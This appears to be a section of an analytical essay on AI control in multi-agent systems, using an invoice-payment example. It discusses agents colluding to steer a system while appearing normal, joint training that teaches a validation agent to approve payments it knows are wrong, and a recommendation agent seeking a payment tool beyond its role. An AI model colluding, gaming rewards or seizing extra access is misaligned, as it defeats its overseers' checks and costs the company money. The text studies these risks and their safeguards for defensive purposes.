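### What makes collusion easier

*Colosseum* (2026) defines collusion as coordination by some of the agents to steer a system away from its official objective while they still appear to take part normally. It measures the damage as regret. If *F* is the official objective, *x* the agents' combined choices and *x*\* the best choices available, then

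regret = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

If the best choice of suppliers would save the company $10,000 and the agents' choices save $7,000, the regret is $3,000. Incompetent agents can produce the same figure, so testers would also need to run the agents without letting them communicate and see whether the regret falls.

Drexler lists six conditions that affect whether collusion can succeed. The last column applies them to the invoice system.

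| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few have to take part | Many have to take part | Two may be enough: the recommendation and validation agents |
| Refusals | The scheme survives them | A single refusal ends it | The validation agent can end it alone |
| Similarity | Agents share a history and objectives | Their histories and objectives differ | Often the same model |
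| Communication | Any agent can reach any other | Channels are few and limited | Through the orchestrator and any shared storage |
| Repetition | Agents meet repeatedly and see the results | Each decision stands alone | Hundreds of similar invoices, unless no memory carries over |
| Knowledge | All the agents understand the situation | They know little about it | Prompts may describe the whole system |

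Drexler expects practical systems to make collusion hard, because developers will want varied proposals and several critics anyway. A small company has less reason to want them. It may run five agents on one model, with one critic and a shared folder, which would create several of the conditions that make collusion easier.

As with ordinary mistakes, adding critics helps only if they behave differently from one another, and letting any one of them block a plan means rejecting more good plans.

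### Harmful wholes built from harmless parts

A system of narrow agents can do harm even if the agents do not collude. Suppose the orchestrator's model tends to use up whatever budget it has. It asks one agent to register a new supplier, another to order a building inspection, a third to check the invoice against the order and a fourth to pay. Each agent does its job correctly, but the company pays for an inspection it did not need. The validation agent cannot catch this because it has only the invoice and the order, which match.

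Drexler acknowledged this kind of problem in 2019, warning that linked services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He called for further research but did not offer a solution.

Limiting the information agents receive makes the problem worse. An agent with little information about the system has trouble joining a scheme, but it also has trouble recognizing one. If the validation agent received the orchestrator's full plan, it could check why the building needed an inspection. However, the plan would also expose it to more text that might mislead it and more information about how to get a payment through.

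A separate reviewer could see the whole task but have no power except to stop it. Hossain and colleagues' data-tracking monitor, an example of this approach, compared actions with the user's explicit instructions. But buying an unnecessary inspection may break no instruction, so a person or another model would have to judge whether the purchase made sense.

### Training the agents together

Roles that are separate in a system's design may not stay separate after training. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi at expert level. It has three networks with distinct names and jobs, one of which seems to be a model of how the game works. But its developers trained all three together to choose winning moves, so the networks have to work well as a chain, but none has to represent the game in a way that makes sense by itself.

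The same could happen to the invoice agents. Suppose engineers train them together, with a reward of 1 for each paid invoice, a penalty of 5 for each wrong payment that someone later discovers, and nothing for a rejected invoice. If people discover only 10% of wrong payments, the average reward for approving a wrong invoice is

1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

Training would therefore teach the validation agent to approve invoices it could identify as wrong. The engineers would need a penalty above 10 to reverse this, and they can't calculate that figure without knowing how many wrong payments go undiscovered. The retrieval agent might also learn to phrase its summaries in whatever way gets them approved.

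The engineers could instead train the validation agent separately, on proposals with planted errors, and reward it for correct decisions. This preserves its role but requires labeled examples for every agent. It may also lower the overall score, since Ought concedes that training a whole system together can almost always improve any single measure. Ought bases its case against joint training on how such training works, not on an experiment with language-model agents, so it does not show how quickly agents would depart from their roles in practice.

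Drexler was more optimistic that developers would keep components separate, although broad training makes them better. A self-driving system trained only on roads, for example, may learn too little about children chasing balls, which is more common on playgrounds. Language models have since weakened the case for separation by combining many kinds of knowledge in one model. They have also made it easy to fill every role with the same model, which removes the diversity that the critic and competitor systems in Drexler's proposal were supposed to have.

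### Pressure to merge the roles

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that "tool AI", which only gives answers for people to act on, will lose to AI that can act, partly for economic reasons. If a person's review takes eight of the ten minutes needed to handle an invoice, even infinitely fast software can only cut the total to eight minutes. As the software gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so competitors have more reason to remove it.

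Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to examine and how long to work on a problem. An agent that can decline to act should always be able to do at least as well as a tool.

Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as high-frequency trading or missile defense. For strategic decisions, people usually have time to choose, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Senior people also have their own reasons to keep their authority. This reply is more convincing for a contract with a new supplier than for thousands of routine payments.

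Gwern's forecast that people would prefer agents has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI companies now build agents because users want them. But a role-separated system is not a tool in Gwern's sense, because its retrieval agent can choose what to search for and its executor can make payments without waiting for a person. Separating the roles still makes the system slower and more expensive.

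The claim that an agent can always match a tool is also true only if the agent learns when not to act, which is doubtful if the model is misaligned. A company has good reason to keep the roles separate if it loses more from one bad payment than it saves by making a thousand payments quickly.

Pressure to merge roles can also come from inside the system. *Tools want to become agents* observes that an AI asked for the best plan may notice that it is itself the most useful resource available. The recommendation agent, asked how to reduce late payments, might propose that it be given the payment tool. Ought describes an evaluator that would reject any change that blurs the roles, but admits that this works only if the difference between separate and merged roles is fairly clear.

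### Restoring independence and what it costs

Using a different model for the validation agent is the most direct way to reduce shared habits. Models from two developers may still have similar aims if both developers reward completed tasks, and results from Chirra and colleagues suggest that different models will get better at cooperating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way agents can cooperate, by separately choosing whichever option stands out. The company using the system would also have to test and pay for a second model, which may be less accurate than the first, and share its records with another supplier.

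Starting each agent with a fresh context is a cheaper safeguard that prevents an agent from relying on earlier dealings with another, provided they share no storage. But two copies of the same model will still have the same habits, and the agents lose useful history, such as a supplier's explanation of a previous shortfall. Private storage follows the same principle, and it eliminated joint success in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment. Where agents must share files, the researchers recommend giving each agent its own area and logging every use.

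A policy gate written in ordinary code has no aims, so it cannot share those of a misaligned model. It can restrict payments to approved accounts and fixed limits even if every model in the system is misaligned. But people must maintain its rules, and it refuses some legitimate payments. A misaligned model can also still take any harmful action that the rules permit, such as an unnecessary inspection.

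The full open agency model, with many competing proposers and critics, costs the most. One reader of Drexler's 2023 essay guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware as a single system, and argued that the expense would be worthwhile wherever users are accountable for the harm. Anything close to that expense could not be justified for the invoice system's $4,400 order of chairs, but it might be for a ten-year supply contract, where the company makes one decision, has weeks to make it and could lose millions if every adviser has the same bias.
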